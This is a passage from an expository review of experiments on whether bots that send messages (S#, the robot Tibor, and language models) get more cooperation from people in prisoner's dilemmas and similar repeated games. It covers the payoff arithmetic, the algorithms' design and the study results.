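| **$7** | B | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Each row covers only 42 to 49 pairs, but the results were similar in both versions. Notes from B raised B's own rate of rolling by more than 20 percentage points, while notes from A had no detectable effect on either player. If friendly contact were enough, we would expect notes from A to help too. B's notes seem to have worked by letting B, the player facing the temptation, commit herself.

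Of the Bs who promised to roll, 79 per cent did, compared with 33 per cent of those who could have promised and didn't. Part of this gap may be sorting, because people who already mean to roll will find it easier to promise. But sorting can't explain why the chance to write raised the overall rate from 34 to 57 per cent, with the two versions combined.

Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the rise to guilt aversion, a dislike of giving other people less than they expect. Suppose B thinks A expects a roll with probability τ. A then expects $10 × τ on average, and gets nothing if B doesn't roll. If γ measures how strongly B feels guilt, B will roll when 14 − 10γτ < 10, that is, when γτ is greater than 0.4. A person with a γ of 0.5 rolls only if she thinks A is more than 80 per cent sure she will. Promising to roll raises A's expectations, which increases the guilt she would feel if she didn't.

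The evidence fits this account but does not settle it. In all five groups, Bs who rolled thought A had expected more of them than Bs who kept the money did. But the experimenters asked for these guesses after the choices, so someone who had decided to roll may have assumed that A expected it. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, found that changed expectations could not account for the effect of promises, and concluded that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake. Under either explanation, the motive seems to be internal. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the experiment with procedures designed to remove worries about reputation, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the original results.

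How a promise is written also matters. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced the free-form notes with a single ready-made promise that players could choose to send, and it worked much less well than the notes had. A promise may carry more weight when the sender writes it herself, which may also matter in bot experiments that offer people a fixed menu of phrases.

Messages might also lead people to cooperate by suggesting that cooperation is normal in that setting. The evidence for this is weaker. Notes from A could have sent this signal, but they had no effect. Makovi and colleagues showed participants statements about shared norms, which had small and uncertain effects. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the effect of group discussion in early experiments largely to commitments that people made and kept, which again points to promises as the explanation.

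### How large is the effect overall?

*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of the effect of communication on cooperation between people. On average, communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (d = 1.01). Talking face to face had a much larger effect (d = 1.21) than written messages (d = 0.46). Whether people communicated before or during a repeated game made no statistically significant difference.

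A larger review has since found a smaller effect. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and cooperation*, compared nine features of such games and found that communication and sanctions raised cooperation most. The *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* puts the effect of communication at 0.46 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.34 to 0.59), based on 191 estimates from 76 studies. The effect of punishment was 0.60 and that of reward 0.46. Communication helped more when the players' interests conflicted more.

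The new average happens to match Balliet's figure for written messages, the more relevant figure for bots that type. If half of people cooperate without communicating, an effect of this size would raise cooperation by about 20 percentage points. That is close to the rise in the trust game and well below the 53 points that Dvorak and Fehrler found. Results vary widely between experiments. The review's predicted range for a new study runs from −0.69 to 1.62, so communication could fail to raise cooperation in a particular game, or even lower it.

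### What should carry over to bots?

A bot can make cooperation worthwhile for people if it behaves predictably and says truthfully how it will behave, and if people believe it. It doesn't need feelings or a use for money. If talk helps people coordinate with bots in this way, cooperation should jump in the first round of a supergame, before anyone has seen a move. One conversation at the start should achieve most of the gain as long as both sides can see each other's choices, and a bot that makes clear it will retaliate against defection should get more cooperation than one that only offers reassurance.

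People may not feel guilty about letting down a program if they think it expects nothing from them, and they did report less guilt about exploiting AI than about exploiting other people. Vanberg's explanation is more hopeful for bots, because people who dislike breaking their word may dislike it whoever is listening. The trust game suggests that the human's own promise matters most here, so a bot that talks without letting people answer might not get any extra cooperation.

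A one-shot game would help separate these possibilities. If people cooperate more after chatting with a bot they will never meet again, they can't be coordinating out of self-interest. In a repeated game, people could cooperate more because their beliefs have changed, because they are reluctant to break promises, or for both reasons.

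## Does the same algorithm get more cooperation once it can send messages?

When Crandall and colleagues gave their algorithm a menu of phrases, it and its human partner both cooperated in twice as large a share of rounds. The algorithm's messages may not explain the whole increase, because the messages people sent changed how it played, and people did not know whether their partner was a machine.

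### A strong player that failed with people

The researchers first looked for a bot that played well without words. They pitted 25 existing algorithms against one another in a large family of two-player games in which each player chose between two moves. The games lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. The researchers ranked the algorithms on six measures, including average payoff against all partners and the worst result against any one of them. S++ ranked first or second on every measure at every length. A generous form of tit-for-tat did well in prisoner's dilemmas, but its average rank over the whole set of games was about 15. S++ also learned quickly. Many learning algorithms need thousands of rounds to start cooperating, if they ever do, and no human volunteer will play for that long.

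In a first study with people, participants played four games of at least 50 rounds each with another person, S++ or a simpler learning algorithm. Two copies of S++ learned to cooperate with each other, but S++ and a human reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Human pairs did no better, so the problem was not peculiar to machines. Crandall and colleagues suspected that S++ lacked the talk that people normally use to sort out such situations.

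### How S++ chooses its moves

Before the game, S++ prepares a set of complete strategies, which the researchers call experts. During the game, it repeatedly picks one to follow for a few rounds.

The experts come from a list of bargains that the two players could strike. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. S++ looks for the joint plan with the highest value of

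ω × (its own payoff) + (1 − ω) × (its partner's payoff)

and repeats the search for several weights ω between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.5, the best plan is for both to cooperate. With 0.9, it is for S++ to defect while the partner cooperates, and with 0.1 the roles are reversed. S++ then adds plans that alternate between two of these:

| Plan | S++ earns per round | Partner earns per round |
|---|---|---|
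| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| S++ always defects alone | 5 | 0 |
| Partner always defects alone | 0 | 5 |
| Alternate: both cooperate, then S++ defects alone | 4 | 1.5 |
| Alternate: both cooperate, then partner defects alone | 1.5 | 4 |
| Take turns defecting alone | 2.5 | 2.5 |

S++ keeps five plans, some fair and some lopsided, and turns each into two experts. One expert carries out its side of the plan whatever the partner does. The other is a trigger strategy, which punishes a partner who departs from the plan until the partner has earned less than the plan would have given. Suppose the plan is mutual cooperation and the partner defects, earning 5 points instead of 3. If both players then defect, the partner has 6 points after one round of punishment, the same as from two rounds of cooperation. After a second round the partner has 7 instead of 9, and the punishment ends. If the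 partner instead cooperates during the first round of punishment, they earn nothing for it and have 5 points instead of 6, so the punishment ends after that round.

A trigger strategy can also enforce an unfair plan. In the fourth row of the table, the partner gets only 1.5 points a round, but that is more than the 1 point it could guarantee itself by defecting. A partner that cares only about points might therefore accept the plan.

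Three more experts bring the total to 13. One of them guarantees a minimum payoff, and another learns which response to the partner's play gives the highest payoff.

To choose among the experts, S++ keeps an aspiration level, α(t), which is the average payoff per round that it currently aims for. It also estimates each expert's potential, ρ_j(t), the most that following expert e_j could be expected to earn. Only experts whose potential reaches the aspiration level stay in the running:

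E(t) = {e_j : ρ_j(t) ≥ α(t)}

S++ picks one of these by a "satisficing" rule, meaning one that looks for a good enough option and not necessarily the best. It follows that expert for m rounds and then moves its aspiration towards R, the average payoff it received in those rounds:

α(t + m) ← λ^m α(t) + (1 − λ^m)R

The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more slowly the aspiration changes.

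Suppose m is 3 and λ is 0.9, so that λ^m is 0.729, and S++ starts with an aspiration of 3. The fair plan and those that favour S++ pass the filter, but the plan worth 1.5 to S++ and 4 to its partner does not. Suppose S++ follows the trigger strategy that offers mutual cooperation, and the partner defects in all three rounds. S++ earns 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.67, and its new aspiration is 0.729 × 3 + 0.271 × 0.67 = 2.37. If S++ keeps earning 1 a round, its aspiration falls to 2.00, 1.73, 1.53 and then 1.39. The plan worth 1.5 therefore passes the filter after 15 rounds, and S++ might then choose it, even though it is worth half the initial aspiration.

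If the partner cooperates instead, R is 3, the aspiration stays at 3 and nothing prompts S++ to change its plan. But its moves alone can be hard to interpret. It might be cooperating as part of the fair plan or the one in which it defects every other round, and it might be defecting to exploit the partner or as a punishment that is about to end.

### What S# adds

S# can tell its partner which of these is happening. Each expert has a state machine, a kind of flow chart in which events in the game change the state and trigger particular phrases. An expert that offers a fair plan and punishes departures from it first proposes the plan and threatens to punish a partner who doesn't follow it. It praises a partner who does. If the partner departs from the plan, the expert complains, and if the partner profited, it announces a punishment. It sends gloating messages while the punishment lasts, then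 forgives the partner and proposes the plan again. The menu had 19 phrases, and MIT Technology Review's *AI Can Beat Us at Poker* gives "Do as I say, or I'll punish you" and "Give me another chance" as examples.

The messages describe what the current expert is set to do, so they are usually true. They also tell a selfish partner that S# will cooperate and that it will retaliate.

The second addition is a response to what the partner proposes. S# identifies the experts whose plans match the partner's latest proposal, a set written E_cong(t), and applies the aspiration filter only to those:

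E(t) = {e_j ∈ E_cong(t) : ρ_j(t) ≥ α(t)}

If no expert passes, S# uses the original filter. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the aspiration had dropped to 2.37, the partner now proposes that both always cooperate. S++ could still pick the expert that aims for 4 points a round at the partner's expense. S# would rule that expert out and choose one that offers the fair plan. If the aspiration were 3.2, the fair plan would fall short of it, so S# would ignore the proposal.

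A partner could abuse this by proposing cooperation and then defecting, so S# gives less weight to proposals from someone who doesn't follow their own. It also speaks less to a partner who ignores its plans, partly to avoid giving away its intentions and partly because people use the silent treatment as a punishment. In a companion study, *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018), the chance that the bot speaks starts at 100 per cent and falls by ten percentage points each time the partner fails to follow a proposal, reaching 10 per cent after nine failures.

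### Twice as much mutual cooperation

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies, with 220 participants and 472 repeated games. The doubling comes from the last study, in which 66 volunteers played with S# and with each other. When messages were possible, people chose from the same phrases as S#. S# without messages is the same algorithm as S++.

The study used three games: the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game, in which the best arrangement is to take turns. In Oudah and colleagues' version of the Alternator Game, if one player makes the most aggressive move and the other yields, the first gets 100 points and the second gets 40. If both are aggressive, they get nothing, and if both yield, they get 40 each. Taking turns earns each player an average of 70. Messages can therefore help in different ways. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can see how to cooperate but are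 tempted to defect, whereas in the Alternator Game they first have to think of taking turns and then agree who goes first.

Without messages, neither human pairs nor pairs of a human and S# cooperated often. Across the three games, messages doubled the proportion of mutual cooperation for both kinds of pair. Players with a higher share of rounds with mutual cooperation also earned more (a correlation of 0.91). Jacob Crandall told MIT Technology Review that once the machine talks, "there's a completely different response from people".

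Messages also helped pairs reach two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation sooner. We would expect this if messages change people's beliefs about a partner before they have learned much from its moves. But players could send messages before every round, so we can't tell from the study whether a single exchange at the start would have been enough.

Unlike Anwar and Georgalos, Crandall and colleagues paired people with both S# and human partners, with and without messages, so they could compare the effect of talk for each kind of partner. Messages increased cooperation by about the same proportion whether the partner was S# or a person. People who could exchange messages also rated S# and human partners similarly for intelligence, clarity of intentions and usefulness of communication, and they judged S# to be human about as often as they did real people. S# got these results even though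 it sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise.

These comparisons involve small samples. The analysis of how fast cooperation began had 36 pairs for each kind of pairing that involved people, or about a dozen per game if they were spread evenly. A test with so few pairs could easily miss a moderate difference between S# and a human partner. The doubling is a much larger effect and less likely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

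### Broken agreements

Two copies of S# that could exchange messages cooperated far more consistently than any pair that included a human. Even two copies that couldn't communicate cooperated about as often as people who could exchange messages. Crandall and colleagues attributed the difference to two habits.

The first habit is loyalty. After a few rounds of mutual cooperation, S# rarely departed from it, because the algorithm keeps a strategy that continues to meet its aspiration level. Many people did depart from cooperation, and they nearly always earned fewer points as a result. The second habit is honesty. S# typically carried out the plans it proposed, while a sizable share of participants broke some of their commitments.

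The researchers then estimated that human pairs would have cooperated nearly as much as two copies of S# if everyone had been loyal and honest in these ways but had otherwise played as they did. This was calculated, not tested in an experiment, and it rests on the strong assumption that nothing else would change. People who met only loyal partners might have trusted them sooner or been more tempted to take advantage of them. Still, the estimate suggests that messages had most of the effect they could have had on starting cooperation, and that much of the remaining shortfall came from people abandoning it later. It also means that the doubling, which was found with a bot whose words matched its moves, may not hold for a bot that breaks its promises.

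### Was it what the bot said?

People and the bot could both send messages, and the bot took people's proposals into account when choosing an expert. This can raise mutual cooperation even if people behave the same way. For example, a person might cooperate in 30 of 50 rounds with or without messages. If the silent bot cooperates in 12 of those 30 rounds and the bot that responds to proposals cooperates in 24, mutual cooperation doubles.

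Other versions of the algorithm help to separate these effects:

| Study | Quiet version | Talking version | What rose with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crandall and colleagues, final study | Neither side sends messages | Both sides send messages, and the bot responds to proposals | Mutual cooperation |
| Crandall and colleagues, Block Game | Neither side sends messages | The bot sends messages but doesn't respond to any | The bot's payoff |
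| Oudah and colleagues, first study | The person can write, and the bot responds to proposals but sends nothing | The same, except that the bot also sends messages | The person's cooperation |
| Oudah and colleagues, second study | The person can write, but the bot neither responds nor sends anything | The person can write, and the bot responds and sends messages | The person's cooperation |

In the Block Game, two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three, and score points if their blocks form a valid set. They can settle for a fair split worth 18 points each, or one can take the best set for 40 and leave the other with 10. If they alternate between those two roles from round to round, they average 25 each, so both do better by agreeing to alternate than by splitting fairly. S#-, an early version of S#, sent messages but ignored any it received. People's proposals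 therefore could not affect which strategy it chose, yet it scored substantially more with people when it could send messages. The gain must have come from how people responded to its messages, or from their feeling bound by the messages they sent.

The first study by Oudah and colleagues rules out the second possibility. Ninety-six people at the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi each played four games of 50 rounds, including the three described above. In every game they could write to the bot, and it responded to their proposals in the same way, but in one game it never wrote back. People cooperated less with this silent version than with any of the three that spoke, including one that mostly insulted them. The difference was highly significant. The study measured only the human's cooperation, counting a person as cooperating in a round if, given the bot's move, they chose the action that was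 best for the bot.

This is better evidence that a bot's words themselves raise people's cooperation than the doubling is. But when people can send messages, a bot that never replies may seem rude or hostile rather than merely quiet, particularly to someone who has just played with a talkative partner. Some of the gap may therefore come from people cooperating less with a bot that ignores them. The silent versions also returned people's cooperation less often than the others did, so by the later rounds people were responding to different moves as well as to the silence.

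In the second study, 48 people at Brigham Young University in Utah played the same games, and S# again got more cooperation when it spoke and responded to proposals than when it did neither. A polite version that never stated a plan did no better than the silent one, which suggests that talking alone was not enough. Neither study tested responding to proposals separately from speaking. When Crandall's team had copies of S# play each other, speaking and responding both helped, so responding probably accounts for part of the doubling with people.

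### Retaliation without an explanation

Oudah and colleagues also varied the decision rule in their first study. Half of the participants played with S#, and the other half with EEE#, an algorithm that chooses among the same experts in a different way. EEE# usually follows the expert with the highest estimated payoff but occasionally tries one at random. It was much more lenient than S#. After a person exploited it, EEE# retaliated in the next round 27 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for S#.

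When the bots sent polite or emotionless messages, people cooperated more with S# than with the lenient EEE#. When the bots were silent, people cooperated more with EEE#. Each of these comparisons barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers made many of them. But the overall finding that the effect of talk depended on the decision rule is much firmer.

One explanation is that people interpret retaliation differently when the bot explains it. A bot that can talk can say why it is about to defect and that it will cooperate again afterwards. Without that message, the same defection may look like spite or greed and provoke another in return. People's ratings fit this explanation, since they considered the silent S# less trustworthy than the silent EEE#, but there was no such difference between the versions that spoke. Silent S# also ended up in rounds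 in which neither player did well more often than any other version did.

So the gains from a better decision rule and from talk depend on each other and shouldn't simply be added together. In these games a firm rule helped only when the bot could explain it, and talk helped a firm bot more than a lenient one. Being unable to talk may have limited S++ in the same way in the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, even with people who thought it was human.

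More cooperation with the bot did not bring people more money. Participants earned more with EEE#, which they could often exploit without consequence, than with S#. They still liked the talking versions of S# well enough. In the polite and emotionless versions, people rated the two algorithms equally well on character and on whether they would like to play with them again.

### Who did people think was talking?

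All of these results come from people who didn't know whether they were playing with a person or a robot. Oudah and colleagues told participants that each partner could be either. They recruited people in groups, seated them out of one another's sight and forbade them to reveal who they were or to ask. They also added delays to make the bot seem more human. A computerised voice read out the bot's messages, but this didn't identify it as a bot, because participants had no reason to think a human's typed messages would sound different.

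The secrecy was reasonable because the researchers wanted to find out whether an algorithm could match people at winning cooperation. It leaves open, though, how much of the gain would remain if people knew they were playing with an algorithm. Messages might make up for the drop in cooperation that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found when they disclosed that the silent S++ was a bot, because messages show people what the algorithm is doing. But a threat or a word of forgiveness may lose some of its force once people know that a flow chart selected it.

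Crandall and colleagues restricted people to the phrases available to S#, which helped hide whether a partner was human. People could not give themselves away by joking, making a typing error or asking about the weather. The restriction also meant that S# did not have to understand ordinary language, which no algorithm of this kind could do at the time. It probably had mixed effects on cooperation. A list of proposals, threats and offers of forgiveness may prompt people to consider plans they would otherwise have missed. But menu phrases may have less effect than people's own words, as ready-made promises did in Charness and Dufwenberg's work. Oudah and colleagues let people add up to 30 messages of their own in each game, but told them to use the menu for proposals, which were the only messages that could influence the bot's choice of expert.

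## Which messages matter, plans or personal touches?

A bot's messages raise cooperation most reliably when they tell people what it plans to do. Without a plan, expressive talk helped in one experiment with a robot, but polite talk did no better than silence in another with an on-screen bot. The robot experiment also fills a gap in the work on S#, because participants could see that their partner was a machine.

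In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) wanted to know why the algorithm S# so often fails with people when it can't speak. They ran four studies using the same game. The players were two people in the first study, two bots in the second, and a person and a robot in the third. In the fourth, people played with a human partner who was secretly following the algorithm's instructions.

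### A safe way to cooperate and a risky one

The game, called the Block Dilemma, is a version of the Block Game described earlier, in which two players take turns picking blocks until each has three. The blocks differ in shape, colour and value. Three blocks make a valid set if they have the same colour, the same shape, or nothing in common. A player with a valid set earns the total value of the blocks. A player without one loses a quarter of the total, so a player with three mismatched blocks worth 80 cents loses 20 cents.

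The squares are worth far more than any other set. Whiting and colleagues call it bullying when one player takes them every round. If the players spoil each other's sets, both lose money. Players can cooperate in two ways. In "aloof cooperation", both settle for a fairly good set and hardly need to deal with each other. In "efficient cooperation", one takes the squares and the other the triangles, and they swap in the next round. Taking turns pays more on average, but whoever gives up the squares first has to rely on the partner to swap.

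The points from the earlier version show how much trust it takes to yield first. The safe split pays each player 18 a round, while taking turns pays one player 40 and the other 10. A player who yields first therefore gets 10 instead of 18, but gets 40 in the next round if the partner yields in return. Over two rounds, yielding first is worth the risk if the chance of that is at least 36 per cent, assuming that a partner who doesn't yield goes back to the safe split. If such a partner would instead take the best set again, leaving the first player with another 10, the chance has to be at least 53 per cent. The players in Whiting and colleagues' study faced the same kind of choice, but for larger sums.

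In the first study, 20 pairs of people played 15 rounds for real money, without knowing how many rounds there would be. Ten pairs could talk as much as they liked. The other ten could not talk, and blinders let them see the blocks but not each other's faces. The silent pairs cooperated in most rounds, but always in the safe way, and never took turns with the squares. Many of the talking pairs did take turns, some from the first round. People who could talk earned an average of $1.08 a round, compared with $0.67 for those who couldn't.

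Players used conversation to agree on who would take which set. Some saw at once that taking turns with the squares was best, while others worked it out together. In one pair, the player who picked first realised he could always take the squares, and did so for three rounds. His partner wondered aloud, in a friendly way, whether retaliation would be a good strategy, then tried it, which left both without a valid set. In the next round the first player let his partner have the squares, and they took turns from then on. Players could also agree on a mistaken plan. One proposed alternating between the red and the blue sets, the partner agreed without checking the sums, and they kept to that plan throughout.

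### What the robot said and what it showed

When Whiting and colleagues paired copies of S# with each other, however, the copies often ended up taking turns with the squares, even without messages, and almost never settled for the safe split. S# initially aims for more than the safe split gives, so in the early rounds it tries either to take turns or to get the squares every time. Both plans can begin with the same move, so a person who sees a silent partner take the squares can't tell whether their own turn is coming.

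In the third study, S# controlled a robot named Tibor, which had a gripper for moving the blocks and a screen for a face. Forty-five people each played 15 rounds with it. The researchers varied two kinds of signal independently. The strategy messages were spoken proposals and statements of what Tibor expected its partner to do. The personal touches were facial expressions such as joy, anger and sadness, spoken remarks about its feelings, and eyes that blinked and followed the person's face and hands. Without the personal touches, Tibor's face stayed neutral and still.

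| | No strategy messages | Strategy messages |
|---|---|---|
| **No personal touches** | Cooperation in about 25% of rounds | More than twice as much |
| **Personal touches** | More than twice as much | More than twice as much |

People could speak to Tibor in all four conditions, using a fixed set of phrases such as "That's not fair", and S# took their proposals into account. The differences between conditions therefore come from the robot's signals, not from people's chance to make proposals or promises. The percentages count rounds in which the pair reached either form of cooperation, so they also depend on how the robot played.

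Strategy messages clearly increased cooperation, and especially the efficient kind. They also made both players richer:

| Earnings per round | Person | Partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people, free talk** | $1.08 | $1.08 | $2.16 |
| **Two people, no talk** | $0.67 | $0.67 | $1.34 |
| **Person and robot, with strategy messages** | $0.76 | $1.04 | $1.80 |
| **Person and robot, without strategy messages** | $0.46 | $0.76 | $1.22 |

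Strategy messages raised social welfare, including the robot's payoff, by 58 cents a round, or 48 per cent. The person gained 30 cents from the messages and the robot 28, though the robot earned more than the person both with and without them. If only human earnings count, the benefit is 30 cents a round, or $4.50 over a game.

A person whose robot explained its plans earned only 9 cents a round more than a person playing with a silent human, and 32 cents less than a person who could talk freely with a human. These figures come from separate studies with different rules for talking, so the exact gaps don't mean much. Still, a person and a talking robot together earned more than two silent people, and most of the extra money went to the robot.

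One reason is that S# also used its messages to ask for more than its share. In 12 of the 22 games with strategy messages, Tibor proposed that it should always get the squares, 32 times in all. Only four of the 22 people made the same demand for themselves. Stating a bot's intentions clearly can help both players even when those intentions are selfish, because the person at least knows what to object to, but it doesn't make the resulting bargain fair.

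### From a proposal to a bargain

Most people didn't need the robot to suggest taking turns. Of the 45 participants, 36 proposed it or agreed to it at some point, including 17 of the 23 whose robot sent no strategy messages. But only 12 made it their first proposal, and nearly everyone also suggested something else, usually a version of the safe split. They seem to have known they could take turns but doubted that it was best, or that the robot would go along with it.

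The robot's signals made more difference to whether people who discussed taking turns eventually did so. When Tibor gave signals of either kind, 23 of 28 did, compared with only three of eight when it gave none.

The five attempts failed in different ways. One person proposed taking turns and tried to follow the plan, but the robot tried to bully them instead. Two others proposed it but refused to give the robot the squares on its turn, which led to repeated fights. Another proposed it but went for a mixed set in a round when the robot meant to give up the squares. The last didn't propose it until the final round. Some of these failures look like misunderstandings that a sentence from the robot could have cleared up. The two people who refused to give up the squares may have been greedy, or may have doubted that a mute robot would ever give them back.

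This also qualifies what the earlier theory of cheap talk suggests about beliefs. A person may believe that a partner wants to cooperate and still fail to cooperate with them, because there are two ways to cooperate and someone has to go first. "I'll cooperate if you do" is nearly a complete plan in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the Block Dilemma it leaves open who gets the squares in this round. Specific proposals should therefore help more in games with several reasonable ways to cooperate than in games with one.

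### Was it the robot or its strategy?

People did much worse with the mute robot than with a silent human. They may have disliked playing with a machine, or S# may have played in a way that silent people can't work with. The two studies also differed in that people could speak to the mute robot but not to the silent human.

In the fourth study, Whiting and colleagues repeated the silent human condition, except that the second player was an assistant who picked whichever blocks S# chose. The ten participants knew that their partner was human, but not that an algorithm was making the decisions.

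The games went much like those with the mute robot. There was significantly more fighting than between two ordinary people, and participants earned only about half as much as with an ordinary human partner. Overall cooperation was also lower, though with only ten games in each group, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.087).

S# evidently still did poorly when a human partner made its moves. Most likely, silent people look for the safe split while S# holds out for something better, and neither recognizes the other's strategy. If so, the strategy messages partly fix a problem that the algorithm created. A bot that accepted the safe split might cooperate with people without messages, although both would then miss the larger gains from taking turns. Whiting and colleagues recommend that machines either play more like people or find ways to make the efficient plan seem more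 attractive and achievable.

The study leaves open whether people cooperate less with a partner because they know it is a robot. The researchers judged the disguised algorithm and the mute robot to be similar by looking at the results, and with ten people in one group and twelve in the other, a moderate drop in cooperation could easily go unnoticed. S# also played so badly with silent partners that there was little cooperation for prejudice to reduce. The larger experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, in which people cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot, is still the better evidence on this point.

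### Did the personal touches work by being personal?

Tibor's expressions and remarks about its feelings raised cooperation even without strategy messages (p = 0.007). The evidence that they led people to take turns with the squares is weaker (p = 0.061).

We can't tell from the published tests whether strategy messages or personal touches worked better. Going by the test statistics, a randomly chosen game with strategy messages has more cooperation than a randomly chosen game without them about 73 per cent of the time. For personal touches, the figure is about 86 per cent. But the two figures rest on different comparisons. The one for personal touches comes from comparing 11 people who had an expressive robot with the 12 who had the mute one. The one for strategy messages comes from comparing all 22 people who heard them with all 23 who didn't, and 11 of those 23 had an expressive robot,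 which already got far more cooperation than the mute one. The effect of strategy messages would probably look larger against the mute robot alone.

All of these groups are small. Three of the 12 people with the mute robot took turns with it for at least two rounds in a row, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent. A doubling or tripling of cooperation is large enough to detect in groups of this size, but the differences between the three kinds of talking or expressive robot are too small. We can't tell whether adding a face and feelings to a robot that already explains its plans increases cooperation enough to justify the effort.

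The label "personal touches" is also imprecise, because a bot's displays of feeling can convey strategy. The researchers chose each of Tibor's expressions to match the internal state of S#, and its spoken feelings also reflected that state. An angry look after the person took the squares gave them some information about how S# rated the outcome, and perhaps about what it would do next. Someone who proposed taking turns could watch Tibor's face for a reaction. A smile after a fair round is friendly, but it also works as a crude message about strategy.

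To separate these two explanations, the researchers would have needed a robot that blinked, followed people with its eyes and smiled at random. If that robot also did better than the mute one, people would be responding to how alive it seemed; otherwise, they were probably reading its face for information.

### The same plans in different voices

Oudah and colleagues came closer to separating what a bot says from how it says it. In their first study, which showed that people cooperate less with a silent bot than with one that speaks, the three speaking versions used the same wording for their proposals. All of them might suggest that the players always choose a certain pair of moves, or alternate between two pairs. They differed in everything around the proposals:

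| Style | Manner | What it might say after a defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Carnegie** | Polite and appreciative | "this won't serve u long-term" |
| **Spock** | Factual, without emotion | "we didn't agree to that" |
| **Biff** | Rude and boastful | "u r so untrustworthy" |
| **Thumper** | Silent | Nothing |

Carnegie followed the advice in Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, such as praising people and not criticising them. It apologised after punishing a partner, while Spock reported the punishment and Biff gloated. The other names come from films and television. Thumper, for example, is the rabbit in *Bambi* who learns to say nothing if he can't say something nice.

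Manner had no clear effect on cooperation, since the researchers reported no significant difference among the three speaking bots. It did affect what people thought of the bot, and they rated Biff's character worse than Carnegie's or Spock's. But Carnegie's warmth gave it no detectable advantage over Spock on any of the main measures, including whether people liked the bot enough to want another game, so avoiding insults seems to have been enough.

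This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a bot needs charm to win cooperation, at least when it also tells people its plans. Each of the 96 participants met all four styles, so this comparison rests on much more data than the one with Tibor. But Biff's insults, like Tibor's face, conveyed strategy as well as emotion. They came after its partner had defected and often warned of punishment, so a person could learn from them how the bot would respond.

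In the second study, the researchers kept one full version of Carnegie and removed specific proposals and warnings of coming punishment from three others. Without these, Carnegie could still urge cooperation in general terms. It might open with "Let's cooperate. What do you think we should do?" and later remark that fighting would cost both players money. This was the polite version described earlier, which did no better than silence.

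Part of the reason may be that the stripped bots also ignored people's proposals. A partner that asks what you think and then ignores the answer could well be more irritating than a silent one. But participants also said they understood the full version's intentions better than the other three versions', which fits the idea that stating its plans helped too.

Tibor's personal touches helped without any spoken plan, which seems to conflict with this result. One difference is that people could still influence the expressive Tibor. They could propose taking turns, see an expression that reflected S#'s assessment of the game, and find that their proposal had changed what the robot did. The stripped Carnegie thanked people for cooperating and apologised after punishing them, but it took no account of their proposals. Tibor also had a body, and people may respond differently to a moving face across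 the table than to messages on a screen. Both explanations fit the results, but neither team tested them.

### Does it help to seem human?

Long before S#, Kiesler, Sproull and Waters (1996) paired people with either another person or a computer in *A Prisoner's Dilemma Experiment on Cooperation with People and Human-Like Computers*. The computer either communicated through text alone or had a more human-like form. After a discussion, most participants proposed to cooperate in the first trial. They kept their promises to the text-only computer about as often as to a person, but kept fewer to the more human-like one. Cooperation also dropped sharply when a partner of any kind avoided discussion.

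In a later experiment, the same group compared a real person with computer agents that looked like a person or a dog (Parise, Kiesler and colleagues, 1999, *Cooperating with Life-Like Interface Agents*). People cooperated with the human-looking agent about as much as with the real person, and less with the dog-like agents. The earlier experiment had linked a human appearance to fewer kept promises, but it compared a human-like computer with plain text rather than with a dog. Computer faces and voices were also crude at the time, so we can't infer much from either result about how people would react to a convincing artificial face today.

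The sharp drop in cooperation when the partner wouldn't discuss the game has held up better. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022) also suggests that exchanging commitments matters. Its participants played six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner identified as an AI or a human. When the partner proposed cooperation and kept to it, about 60 to 80 per cent of people proposed cooperation, committed to it and chose it, whichever kind of partner they had. The experiment varied whether the partner cooperated but not how personal its messages were, so it can't rule out that a warmer AI would have drawn more cooperation.

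The same caution applies to language models, which can be chatty or businesslike depending on their instructions. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people's cooperation with GPT-5.2 didn't depend on human-like cues, emotional language or repeated reassurance. But they kept the model's communication style the same throughout, and they suggest testing a more social or emotional version next.

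## Do people cooperate more with a language model than with a simple bot?

People seem to cooperate with a silent language model about as much as with other silent bots, though the evidence is thin. Two possible advantages of a language model don't seem to make much difference. People who have used ChatGPT know that it can hold a conversation, which may affect how they treat it even in a game where it stays silent, and a language model may also choose better moves than a simple bot.

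### Thirty rounds with three kinds of partner

In *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models*, Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025) had 100 people play a thirty-round prisoner's dilemma against a human, a "classic" bot and a GPT model that chose its moves in real time. In a second experiment, another 192 people played a single round against a human or a language model. People cooperated with language models at high rates, but about 10 to 15 percentage points less than with humans.

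*Humans & AI*, HAI Lab's summary of its work, calls this difference small. However, it is about as large as the 10- and 13-point gaps that the teams of Ishowo-Oloko and Karpus found in the prisoner's dilemma with silent bots of other kinds. If people treated language models more favorably than other bots, we would expect a smaller gap, although comparisons between such different experiments are rough.

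The abstract gives no figure comparing how often people cooperated with GPT and with the classic bot. Any difference could come from GPT's reputation or from its moves.

People also cooperated more with a language model if they had just played with a human, perhaps because they carried a habit of cooperating into the next game. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* examines the reverse effect, of playing with bots on later cooperation with people. When everyone meets several partners, the cooperation rate with each one depends partly on who came before. Varying the order spreads this influence across the partners, but it doesn't show how people would treat a language model if they met it first.

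### One player under three labels

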